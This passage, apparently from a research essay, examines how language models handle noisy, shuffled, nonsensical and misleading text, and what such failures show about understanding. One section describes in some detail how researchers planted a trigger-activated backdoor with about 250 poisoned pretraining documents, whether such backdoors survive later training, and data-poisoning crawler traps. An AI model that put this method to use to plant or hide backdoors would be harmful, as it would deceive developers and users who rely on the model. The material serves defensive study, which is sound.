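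The placement of the noise matters, however. Ru and colleagues added it as one block at the end of the training data, so almost every stretch of 1,024 tokens was all text or all noise. If random tokens had replaced 5% of the words inside ordinary sentences, the model would have had to assign 5% of its probability to junk at every word, raising the loss on clean text by up to $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. That is nearly 2% of a loss of 2.9, or about nine times the increase they measured with a separate block. Readable but poor text is also harder to separate from good text, and Ru and colleagues cite earlier work in which it greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

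They warn that noise can lower accuracy on later tasks even when the loss looks fine, but their evidence is thin. With a simple classifier on top of each model, the model trained without noise averaged 71.2% on four tests, and the models trained with three levels of random noise averaged between 71.1% and 71.3%. The drop they report, to 69.8%, came from a model trained on a different kind of noise, whose token numbers clustered around a single value. With a two-layer classifier, that model did as well as the one trained without noise. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the one trained without it.

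The largest model tested had 774 million parameters, and its loss after 100,000 steps was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without. This result doesn't establish how noise would affect a current model, though the argument about recognising noise should apply at least as well to a model with more capacity.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Earlier experiments on planting backdoors in pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean writing 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 420,000 tokens are enough.

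Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real document, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary. The researchers spread 100, 250 or 500 such documents evenly through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more clean data, at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

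To test a model, they had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the tokens of the text. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Gibberish has high perplexity because its tokens are improbable. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output noticeably worse. The increases in the table are approximate and come from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

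| Model | Clean training tokens | Share made up by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The share fell by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the backdoor did not get weaker. If anything, it was weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, all four model sizes had similar results, at 355 to 460, while 100 documents were not enough for any of them.

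The number of poisoned documents may matter, rather than their share, because clean data provides almost no evidence against the link between the trigger and gibberish. Counterexamples weaken a shortcut, as with the favourable restaurant reviews that mentioned parking, but hardly any clean document contains an arbitrary trigger. Gibberish therefore follows the trigger nearly every time, whether the training data has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution that does occur.

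They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They continued training Pythia-6.9B from its halfway point, with poisoned examples making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed is not always 250, and in these fine-tuning experiments it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

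### What happens after pretraining

Souly and colleagues note that their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and that nobody knows whether the number of examples needed stays constant for much larger models. Producing gibberish or German is also a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples. They didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

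In a small test, training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English cut the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. A developer could use this defence without knowing the trigger, but would need to know what the backdoor did, which developers normally don't.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested more directly whether a backdoor survives later training. It put poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data of models that later learned to write computer commands. It reports that, with one of two poison designs, the backdoor survived clean supervised and reinforcement training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the models produced the planted output at most 0.06% of the time, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. However, 0.1% is about 600 times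 the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, so the experiment does not show that a backdoor planted with a few hundred documents would last.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) instead tried to make a model generally favour one of two things by planting comments in public discussions. This poison had no trigger, and its effect depended on its share of the data. In a model with 65 million parameters, 0.001% poison shifted the model's preference by 3 points, 0.01% by 9.5 points and 0.1% by 18.6 points. Instruction tuning removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%.

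The two results seem to point in opposite directions, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. The difference may be that a general bias affects ordinary answers, and instruction tuning contains thousands of ordinary answers but no examples of a secret trigger unless someone adds them. A backdoor should therefore last longer than a bias. The lack of competing examples is probably also why so few documents are enough to plant one.

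### Web-page debris as a trigger

Triggers can exist without anyone planting them. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used the same gradient method as Wallace and colleagues' search for universal triggers to find short phrases that made RoBERTa-Large worse at guessing missing words in Wikipedia text. The phrases included "Email Cancel Send", "Videos Loading Replay" and "Details DMCA Share", which look like the labels of buttons and links. Xu and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa had learned false associations from badly cleaned web pages.

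They then tested the phrases on classifiers built from RoBERTa with very few examples, 16 to 64 for each label. These classifiers work by filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for instance, the model completes "It was ___" with "good" or "bad". Adding one of the three phrases turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 19% to 36% of cases, depending on the task. An attack counted as successful if any of the three phrases worked, which makes success easier, but three random phrases of the same length managed only 4% to 21%. (The paper's headline average of 49.9% belongs to a set of five-token triggers.)

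Leftover web page text is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven because Xu and colleagues inferred it from how the phrases look and didn't trace them to the training data. The three phrases also worked about as well on classifiers built from BERT (30% on average) as on those built from RoBERTa (29%), even though BERT's training data was books and Wikipedia, which probably contain little text from video players or "Send" buttons. The 30% is hard to interpret without figures for random phrases on BERT. Perhaps any odd string near the blank disturbs a classifier trained on so few examples.

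More training data reduced the problem. Triggers found for classifiers fine-tuned in the usual way, without a blank to fill in, did little better than random words. Xu and colleagues also tried deleting every word whose removal made the text more probable according to GPT-2. On two tasks, this cut the success of the debris phrases from 36% to 12% and from 26% to 8%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points. Deleting words worked much less well against backdoors that they had deliberately trained into a model, which still succeeded at least 80% of the time.

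### Learning from shuffled sentences

Several of the inference models described earlier gave confident answers to shuffled sentences, although they had learned from normal ones. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the pretraining text itself. They moved every word in each sentence of books and Wikipedia to a new position, trained versions of RoBERTa on the result, then fine-tuned them on normal sentences for various tasks.

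The table shows accuracy on MNLI and two other tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in PAWS, whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The last column shows results from a grammar test without fine-tuning, in which the model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

| Pretraining text | MNLI | QNLI | PAWS | Verb agreement |
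|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1% | 92.5% | 94.5% | 91.2% |
| Shuffled, with some four-word groups kept together | 83.8% | 91.7% | 94.3% | 66.9% |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 59.0% |
| Words drawn at random from the whole collection | 71.9% | 66.9% | 58.6% | 65.4% |
| None | 65.7% | 62.2% | 56.6% | not tested |

Completely shuffling the words lowered average accuracy by only 3.3 points across the tasks measured that way. Drawing words at random, which also destroyed the information about which words appear together, lowered it by 18 points. RoBERTa evidently needed pretraining mostly to learn which words appear in the same sentence.

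As the last column shows, this doesn't mean word order is unimportant. The shuffled models were poor at grammar when pretraining ended and seem to have learned what they needed about order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, accuracy on PAWS and several other tasks fell noticeably.

Shuffled text also retains more order than it seems to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found traces of the original order inside models trained on shuffled text. Shuffling whole words before splitting them into tokens leaves the tokens within each word in sequence. Even when the tokens themselves were shuffled, some information remained, because a sentence's length is related to the words likely to be in it. The researchers also found that many tasks outside the usual collection require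 word order, often to an extent that fine-tuning can't supply.

A reader can also often rebuild the original sentence from its shuffled words. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to find the most probable order for a jumble of words. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all the tasks tested, but using the reconstructed order removed most or all of the loss. By that standard, a shuffled sentence keeps too much information to count as nonsense, and a model that learns from it is learning from real language.

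### Learning from invented words

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021), Krishna, Bigham and Lipton pretrained a small network, T5-small, on meaningless documents. A program wrote the sentences by picking at random from 5,000 three-letter strings, such as "aaa" and "baa". The network trained on 100,000 exercises with these documents, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contained a keyword. The researchers then fine-tuned it to summarise real text.

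The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The official T5 had much more pretraining, all on real text.

| Pretraining | CNN/Daily Mail news | XSum news | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Exercises on nonsense | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| The same exercises on Wikipedia | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
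| Official T5 | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

Pretraining on nonsense produced, on average, 95% of the official T5's gain on the CNN and Daily Mail news articles and the basketball reports. It produced only 37% on the other two collections, where summaries are much shorter. Krishna and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of pretraining for summarization may not come from knowledge of language.

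Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to copy, a skill that is useful for summarising news and can be taught with meaningless text. In one exercise, the network received sentences in a scrambled order and had to write them out in the original order. The order of random sentences is unpredictable, but the network could still learn to reproduce the sentences, and this exercise alone raised the CNN/Daily Mail score from 9.9 to 28.6. When the network only had to write the numbers of the sentences in the right order, without copying the sentences themselves, the score was 7.2. A different network design with a built-in ability to copy scored 29.7 without any pretraining, and the nonsense exercises added almost nothing to its score.

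Later work with artificial data also suggests that structure is what matters. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) passed random data through randomly chosen computations, which gave it patterns. A transformer trained on the result predicted six simple datasets better than chance without having trained on any of them. Completely random data was among the least useful. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes similar benefits from other meaningless data, including an earlier result in which text from formal languages was more useful per token than natural language.

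But such data may not be worth the computing time. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compared models given the same amount of computation and found that starting with synthetic data never beat training on natural language throughout. The synthetic data included nested brackets and patterns from cellular automata, and the largest model had 881 million parameters. When the synthetic stage was added as extra computation, it helped models trained on little natural text, but the gain had disappeared by a billion tokens. The models also forgot what they had learned from the synthetic data.

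### Traps for crawlers

Some website owners now feed junk to AI companies' crawlers on purpose. Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, generates an endless maze of slow pages that link to one another, and can fill them with babble. AI Labyrinth, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced two months later, leads unwanted crawlers into pages written by AI. These pages contain real facts unrelated to the website, because Cloudflare wants to waste the crawlers' time and identify them without spreading misinformation. ShieldFont uses a font that shows visitors different text from the characters stored in the page. A simple crawler copies the stored characters. Poison Fountain, a project from 2026, supplies computer code containing mistakes.

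Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these has changed a deployed model, though traps can waste a crawler's time and bandwidth.

Babble is the least likely kind of nonsense to damage a model. Pages of random words resemble Ru and colleagues' noise, which a model can learn to treat separately from real text. The 250-document result is consistent with this, because all 250 documents contained the same trigger and the models behaved normally without it. When a maze of gibberish has no common trigger, a model has nothing to associate the gibberish with. If many website owners agreed on a trigger, a model might produce gibberish when someone typed it, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't make the model useless.

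Faulty code is a more serious kind of poison. It appears in the same contexts as correct code, so a model can't set it aside as noise. But the correct code in those contexts also dilutes its effect, which probably depends on its share of the training data, as it did for the planted comments. If so, a handful of bad files would have little effect among millions of good ones, many of which already contain mistakes.

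Developers can also filter what they collect. They already remove duplicates and boilerplate, and a small language model can flag text that is too improbable. This kind of filter should easily catch random words, most likely including the long strings of random tokens in the documents that Souly and colleagues placed directly in the training data. Ru and colleagues note that random noise isn't difficult to remove in principle, but that developers often don't remove all of it because their computing resources are limited. Code with a subtle mistake resembles normal code, so it would pass this kind of filter. Finding the mistake may require running the program or having a capable model review it.

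Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. It also thinks that getting text into a training set is harder than writing enough of it, because an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

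## What the failures show about understanding

Many people take failures like these as proof that machines don't understand what they read. Their argument has two premises:

1. A reader who understands a text ignores whatever is irrelevant to the question.
2. These systems don't ignore it.

The argument that these systems don't understand text is valid, but neither of its premises is true as stated. The first is that irrelevant words don't mislead anyone who understands a text, yet they do mislead people who understand it. The second, that irrelevant words mislead these systems, is too broad, because "these systems" covers everything from a spam filter to a reasoning model whose score drops by a point or two. Weaker versions of both premises may be true, but they support only a weaker conclusion.

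### How people fail

Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson tested four questions of this sort, after warning participants that some questions might be unanswerable. People gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the relevant facts.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tried to eliminate the illusion. They included "can't say" among the options for every question, so that rejecting the question was an obvious choice. Their 98 participants still chose the expected wrong answer for 49% of the distorted questions. Ignorance may explain some of this, since a separate group of 120 people got only 69.7% of the underlying facts right. In later experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only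 slightly.

The illusion works only if the wrong name resembles the right one, and it disappears if the question mentions Nixon instead of Moses. One explanation is that people compare only parts of a question with what they remember, and answer if enough of those parts fit. This is overstability in people, and it resembles the way AddSent misled the span extractors.

The psycholinguist Fernanda Ferreira proposes a more general explanation for such errors, which is that readers often settle for a "good enough" representation of a sentence. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* applies this idea to the Moses question and to sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have". People tend to accept that sentence, then are surprised by how hard it is to say what it means.

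Irrelevant numbers mislead people too. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A few years later, French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an age from the numbers of animals.

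However, people aren't misled by every irrelevant change. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) reports that changing the numbers in a word problem did not significantly lower human accuracy. AddOneSent's distractors lowered human readers' scores by only 3.4 points.

The rate at which people fail determines how much a machine's failure should count. Let $U$ be the claim that a system understands a passage, and $F$ a failure on a question about it. Then

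$$\frac{P(U\mid F)}{P(\text{not }U\mid F)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(F\mid U)}{P(F\mid \text{not }U)}$$

If readers who understand the Moses question get it wrong half the time, a system's wrong answer can at most halve the odds that it understands, even if every system without understanding would fail. If an AddOneSent distractor misleads only about three in a hundred readers who understand, one error could divide the odds by about thirty. Both estimates assume that a machine that understood would err about as often as a person, which is debatable. Nobody tried the No-Op questions about kiwis on people, so it is hard to judge how much a machine's errors on them count against understanding.

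### Errors that people and models share

Human errors might still be lapses of attention, while a model's errors show how it normally works. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this by giving everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, soup is on a table, somebody turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder.

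People scored 71% on the two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. A small model, gemma-4-12b, scored 61%, but its errors were the most like people's. Across 22 combinations of scenario type and question format, its results correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when the same questions came up again, which suggests that the human errors weren't just carelessness.

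Details that shouldn't matter made a large difference. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder after somebody turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

The 99% of people whose answers about the stew were counted as wrong probably understood the sentence. They may have assumed that the text would mention the stove only if it was heating the stew, since stew is usually cooked on a stove. As with the small kiwis, a sensible guess about why the text mentions something can lead to an answer that the researchers count as wrong.

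Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the source of these errors inside the models. They used activation patching to find two kinds of attention heads. Some responded mostly to changes in the relation that determined the answer, such as "north of" becoming "south of". Others responded mostly to changes in content that shouldn't matter, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Ablating the heads that responded to content made gemma-4-12b's answers much less like people's, while ablating the heads that responded to the relation had less effect than ablating random heads. An analysis of 15 models showed a similar pattern. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both reason by matching patterns, in which the particular objects matter, rather than by applying rules that disregard them.

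The conclusion about people goes beyond this evidence, because similar errors don't prove similar mechanisms and the ablations tested only the models' mechanisms. The result for models may also have a simpler explanation. The heads that responded to content tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect more of the later computation, but Studdiford and Lupyan drew the random heads from the whole network instead of matching them by layer. Ablating the content heads also made the models less accurate. The behavioural result still counts against the first premise, because if sensitivity to irrelevant details proved a lack of understanding, it would prove that the 142 people lacked understanding too.

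Earlier comparisons of models with people gave mixed results. According to *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), a version of GPT-3 fell for 72% of questions with a hidden error like the one about Moses. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in 10 of 12 language experiments and Vicuna in 7. But *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) reports that none of four older models consistently fell for three illusions that fool people.

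### Riddles with the trick removed

People and models can also fail in opposite directions. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer needed a trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

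They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. A hundred people each answered three original riddles and three altered ones. The table shows how often answers were right and how often they relied on a trick or a non-literal reading.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
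| Models, looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People, looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

The models made overstable errors on the altered riddles, often giving the same answer after the meaning had changed. Memorisation seems partly responsible. Given the first 40% of each genuine riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model was more likely to solve a riddle it had memorised, and less likely to solve the altered version.

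People's high score on the altered riddles is weak evidence of flexibility, because someone who always read literally would also score well. The last two rows give better evidence, since people's use of tricks fell by 52 points when no trick was needed, while the models' fell by 33.

Fascendini and colleagues' conclusion that current models lack this kind of flexibility is too broad. They ran all nine models without extended reasoning, though it might have helped the models notice the change. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal answers for most of the altered riddles. The wording also suggests a trick question, because few people would ask how it is "possible" to arrive on Friday, stay for three days and leave on Monday.

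This study may be compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's. If people and models both rely on familiar patterns, they will make the same mistakes where they have learned the same patterns. Both have learned about stew and stoves, but the models had read far more riddles and their answers than most people have.

### Whether a failure shows a missing ability

The second premise also needs more care, because a system can have an ability and fail to use it. Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines need this distinction too. A machine may do badly on a test because of the test's conditions, even if it has the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

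A base language model, which has not had instruction tuning, usually gives higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. But Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that such models seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. Young children can't do this either, although they use language well.

Researchers can test directly whether a model failed to use knowledge it had. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* describes a question about which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. If a model's answer named the artist without correcting the city, the researchers reset the model and asked where the church was. An answer of "Barcelona" shows that the model had the knowledge it needed to correct the first question but didn't use it.

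Some of the failures described earlier look like problems of performance. Kukreja and colleagues found that irrelevant text left the facts about Germany almost intact inside the model. In Qu and Gomes's four-stage account, a misleading clause corrupts the plan of a model that can otherwise plan well. But attributing a failure to performance requires separate evidence, such as a better prompt that restores the right answer without giving it away. Nobody found such evidence for Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF, which had learned to avoid the last sentence.

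Good performance can also hide a lack of competence. BERT's high score on MNLI suggested that it could identify who did what to whom, but the HANS test set showed that it was mostly matching words.

Even a real lack of competence in one system is weak evidence about other systems. Bowman's objection to citing BiDAF's failures as if they were current applies here. To conclude that statistical learning can't produce understanding, one would also have to show that the failure comes from statistical learning itself, rather than from a particular network or its training data. Wang and Bansal's results suggest that the failures on AddSent don't, since statistical learning from more varied examples largely fixed them. Training on text may still have limits that nobody has identified. *Against LLM reductionism* points out that we don't know which abilities can or can't arise from training a model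 to predict the next token.

### Passages full of invented words

If models only matched words, they should fail when the words are unfamiliar. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in passages with invented words. They kept the word order, the small grammatical words, and endings such as "-ed", then asked language models to translate the results into English.

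The sentence "He dragged a second chair", from an unpublished story, became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" when its main words were replaced with invented ones. The new sentence could mean almost anything by itself, but a model given the rest of the passage, also full of invented words, translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word with BLANK in another passage, which explained that US federal law overrides state law. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the main point. Its answer gave cigarette packages as the example instead of hearing aids, but it correctly named Massachusetts, which nothing in the blanked text indicates. The model may have memorized the passage, which comes from a published paper, or drawn on a real legal dispute over tobacco rules in Massachusetts.

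Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have memorized one sports article, because the researchers used it on the day it came out. The model identified its subject as an American football player with 88 receptions for 884 yards and a one-year contract worth $12 million. These numbers were in the altered text, which must have helped a lot. But the translation lost much of the argument. The writer had warned readers not to forget the player's seven years of "relative mediocrity", and Gemini turned these into years of steady growth.

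So the model recovered the subject and the outline, and filled in the rest with typical details. The same thing happened with a Reddit post about whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated it as a question about whether MSG is safe to eat in the United States. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored just the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

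These cases are illustrations, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas promise full results separately. The passages also retain much of the original, like Duan and colleagues' unnatural strings, so they are not really nonsense. But a system that could only match words in a question to words in a passage, as the 2017 span extractors seem to have done, could not produce these translations. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people are worse at this than models. If so, understanding can't require this ability, any more than it can require immunity to the Moses illusion.

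### Rules for languages that don't exist

A model that recovers a familiar kind of story from its outline still depends on familiar patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to make familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together based on how they occur in its training data, without understanding what they mean. Zimmerman and colleagues described the rules of invented languages to five models, gave no examples of correct output, and tested each model 50 times on each set of rules.

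One test used pairs of letters that are rare in English. If a model merely repeated unusual material from its prompt, it would use these pairs whenever the prompt contained them. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's output. When the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, they made up 57%. GPT-4o had responded to the instructions about the letters. Llama, the only base model in the study, didn't reliably distinguish the two prompts.

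The hardest test was to translate into a language written mainly in numbers and punctuation, which required combining about 17 rules. Zimmerman and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. When Qwen could reason first, its median score was 0.65, and it occasionally got the translation exactly right. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and the medians for OLMo and Llama were zero.

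Zimmerman and colleagues set out only to refute the claim that no language model can do more than repeat surface patterns, and a few exact translations are enough to do that. They don't claim that the models understand as people do. Performance fell sharply as the symbols became less familiar, so models that can follow an abstract rule may still depend heavily on how it is presented.

### Finding a sense for strange sentences

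Someone who understands language can often think of a situation in which an odd sentence would make sense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, each write contexts for 200 sentences from collections of implausible or meaningless ones. People rated how much sense the sentences made on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose from about 3.9 without a context to 5.3 with one from Phi and 5.4 with one from Llama.

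The score for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 after Phi and Llama supplied contexts for it. Phi described a world where storms bring objects to life, and Llama described flashes of lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. Neither model could produce a context that made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

Agreement between raters was weak. They may also have felt some pressure to say that a sentence made sense after reading an explanation of it, and the study had no unrelated contexts for comparison. Still, the solution about lightning is hard to explain as a stock response. When Olsen and Padó asked the same models to rate the sentences without a context, the models gave lower ratings than people did. The models could invent a suitable situation on request but apparently didn't do so when judging a sentence alone, which looks like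 another gap between competence and performance.

### Jokes and unfamiliar letters

Models have done worse with text that seems silly but has a point. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,200 examples in six languages. In one, the speaker admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit so much that he has bought all the merchandise.

When models had to choose the right explanation from five, they scored between 77% and 87%. A harder version added "none of the above" as an option, and most scores fell sharply. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 86.8% to 15.5%, and Llama-3-8B from 77.4% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that models don't grasp the layered meaning of such text.

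But guessing among six options would score about 17%, so a score of 1.7% means Llama was consistently choosing the wrong kind of answer. This would happen if "none of the above" was usually right and Llama almost never chose it. In that case, the harder version mostly tests whether a model will reject every explanation offered. People have similar trouble answering "can't say" in the Moses experiments, and Wang and colleagues' main results include no human scores.

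The researchers also couldn't afford to test stronger models such as GPT-5. Among the models they did test, size made a big difference on the harder version. Given English prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 6% and the 14-billion-parameter one scored 46%.

In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) removed even the context. They asked five models which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word, for example whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" was closer to the word for alcoholism. Sixty Italian speakers had already answered the same 50 questions. The models agreed with individual speakers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, and only one result was clearly better than chance. A much simpler program called fastText, which builds a word's vector from the vectors of its letter sequences, agreed with them 66.3%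 of the time.

The speakers' average level of disagreement corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29, so even a program that always gave the most popular answer would have agreed with individual speakers only about 70% of the time. The comparison also favours fastText, because earlier researchers had used it to choose the words. When the question was an invented word and the options were real words, several models did about as well as fastText.

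Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens may be responsible. FastText uses every overlapping sequence of letters, but a language model receives the word in a few fixed pieces, called tokens. GPT-4o's software cuts "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian ending that means "small", but it cuts "silargloipe" into four pieces with no particular meaning. If this explanation is right, the models are missing information about letters that Italian speakers use. This would be a real but fairly narrow difference from human reading. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's models didn't need this information because they could rely on the grammar and the surrounding passage.

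### Form and meaning

Some people doubt that machines understand language for reasons unrelated to distractors. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from the form of language alone. They defined *form* as the marks or sounds of language, and *meaning* as the relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only form, so in their view a model trained only on text lacks what it would need to learn meaning.

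Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. It does well with small talk. Then the other islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. They say the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

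One reply is that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words, which text does contain. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) defends the view that most meanings exist within the system of language. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas make a similar point with an old example, "The gostak distims the doshes." A reader who knows none of these words can still tell that doshes are things a gostak can distim.

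But the same example shows why Bender and Koller might not be persuaded, since a reader can know all that about doshes and still not know what they are. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports a similar result in people, who learned how an invented verb, "blorked", behaves grammatically, though in the first experiment only 5 of 40 could think of a meaning for it. The translations of invented words show that a model can connect unfamiliar forms with familiar English ones, but not whether it knows what the English ones mean, which is Bender and Koller's question.

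Another reply is that the argument about pure form is sound but doesn't describe current models. Many of these models also learn from images and from human judgments of their answers. Their training text also probably reflects a good deal of how real bears and sticks behave, since people wrote it while dealing with such things.

Researchers disagree about whether language models can understand language. In 2023 Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer cited a survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51% said that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense" and 49% said it could not. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems, and that research should work out which systems have which kinds.

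Beckmann and Queloz distinguish between having a concept, knowing how things stand in the world, and grasping a principle that connects many facts, and they argue that language models show signs of all three. They add that a model may have several mechanisms working in parallel on the same task. If so, a model could have both a sound method for solving a problem and a crude shortcut, and a distractor might simply lead it to use the shortcut.

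### Which claims the tests can settle

Tests with misleading text are good at showing what a particular system relies on. If changing only an irrelevant sentence changes the system's answer, the answer depended on that sentence, however one defines understanding. Such tests can also refute claims based on ordinary scores. In 2017, SQuAD scores suggested that systems could read almost as well as people, but adding a single sentence to the passages showed that they couldn't.

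These failures can also support a more limited claim about understanding, such as that a model doesn't keep track of who did what to whom. This requires questions that people reliably get right, some evidence that the prompt or format isn't causing the failure, and several tests that need the same ability. BERT's failure on HANS meets much of this standard, but the error about the small kiwis doesn't meet it yet.

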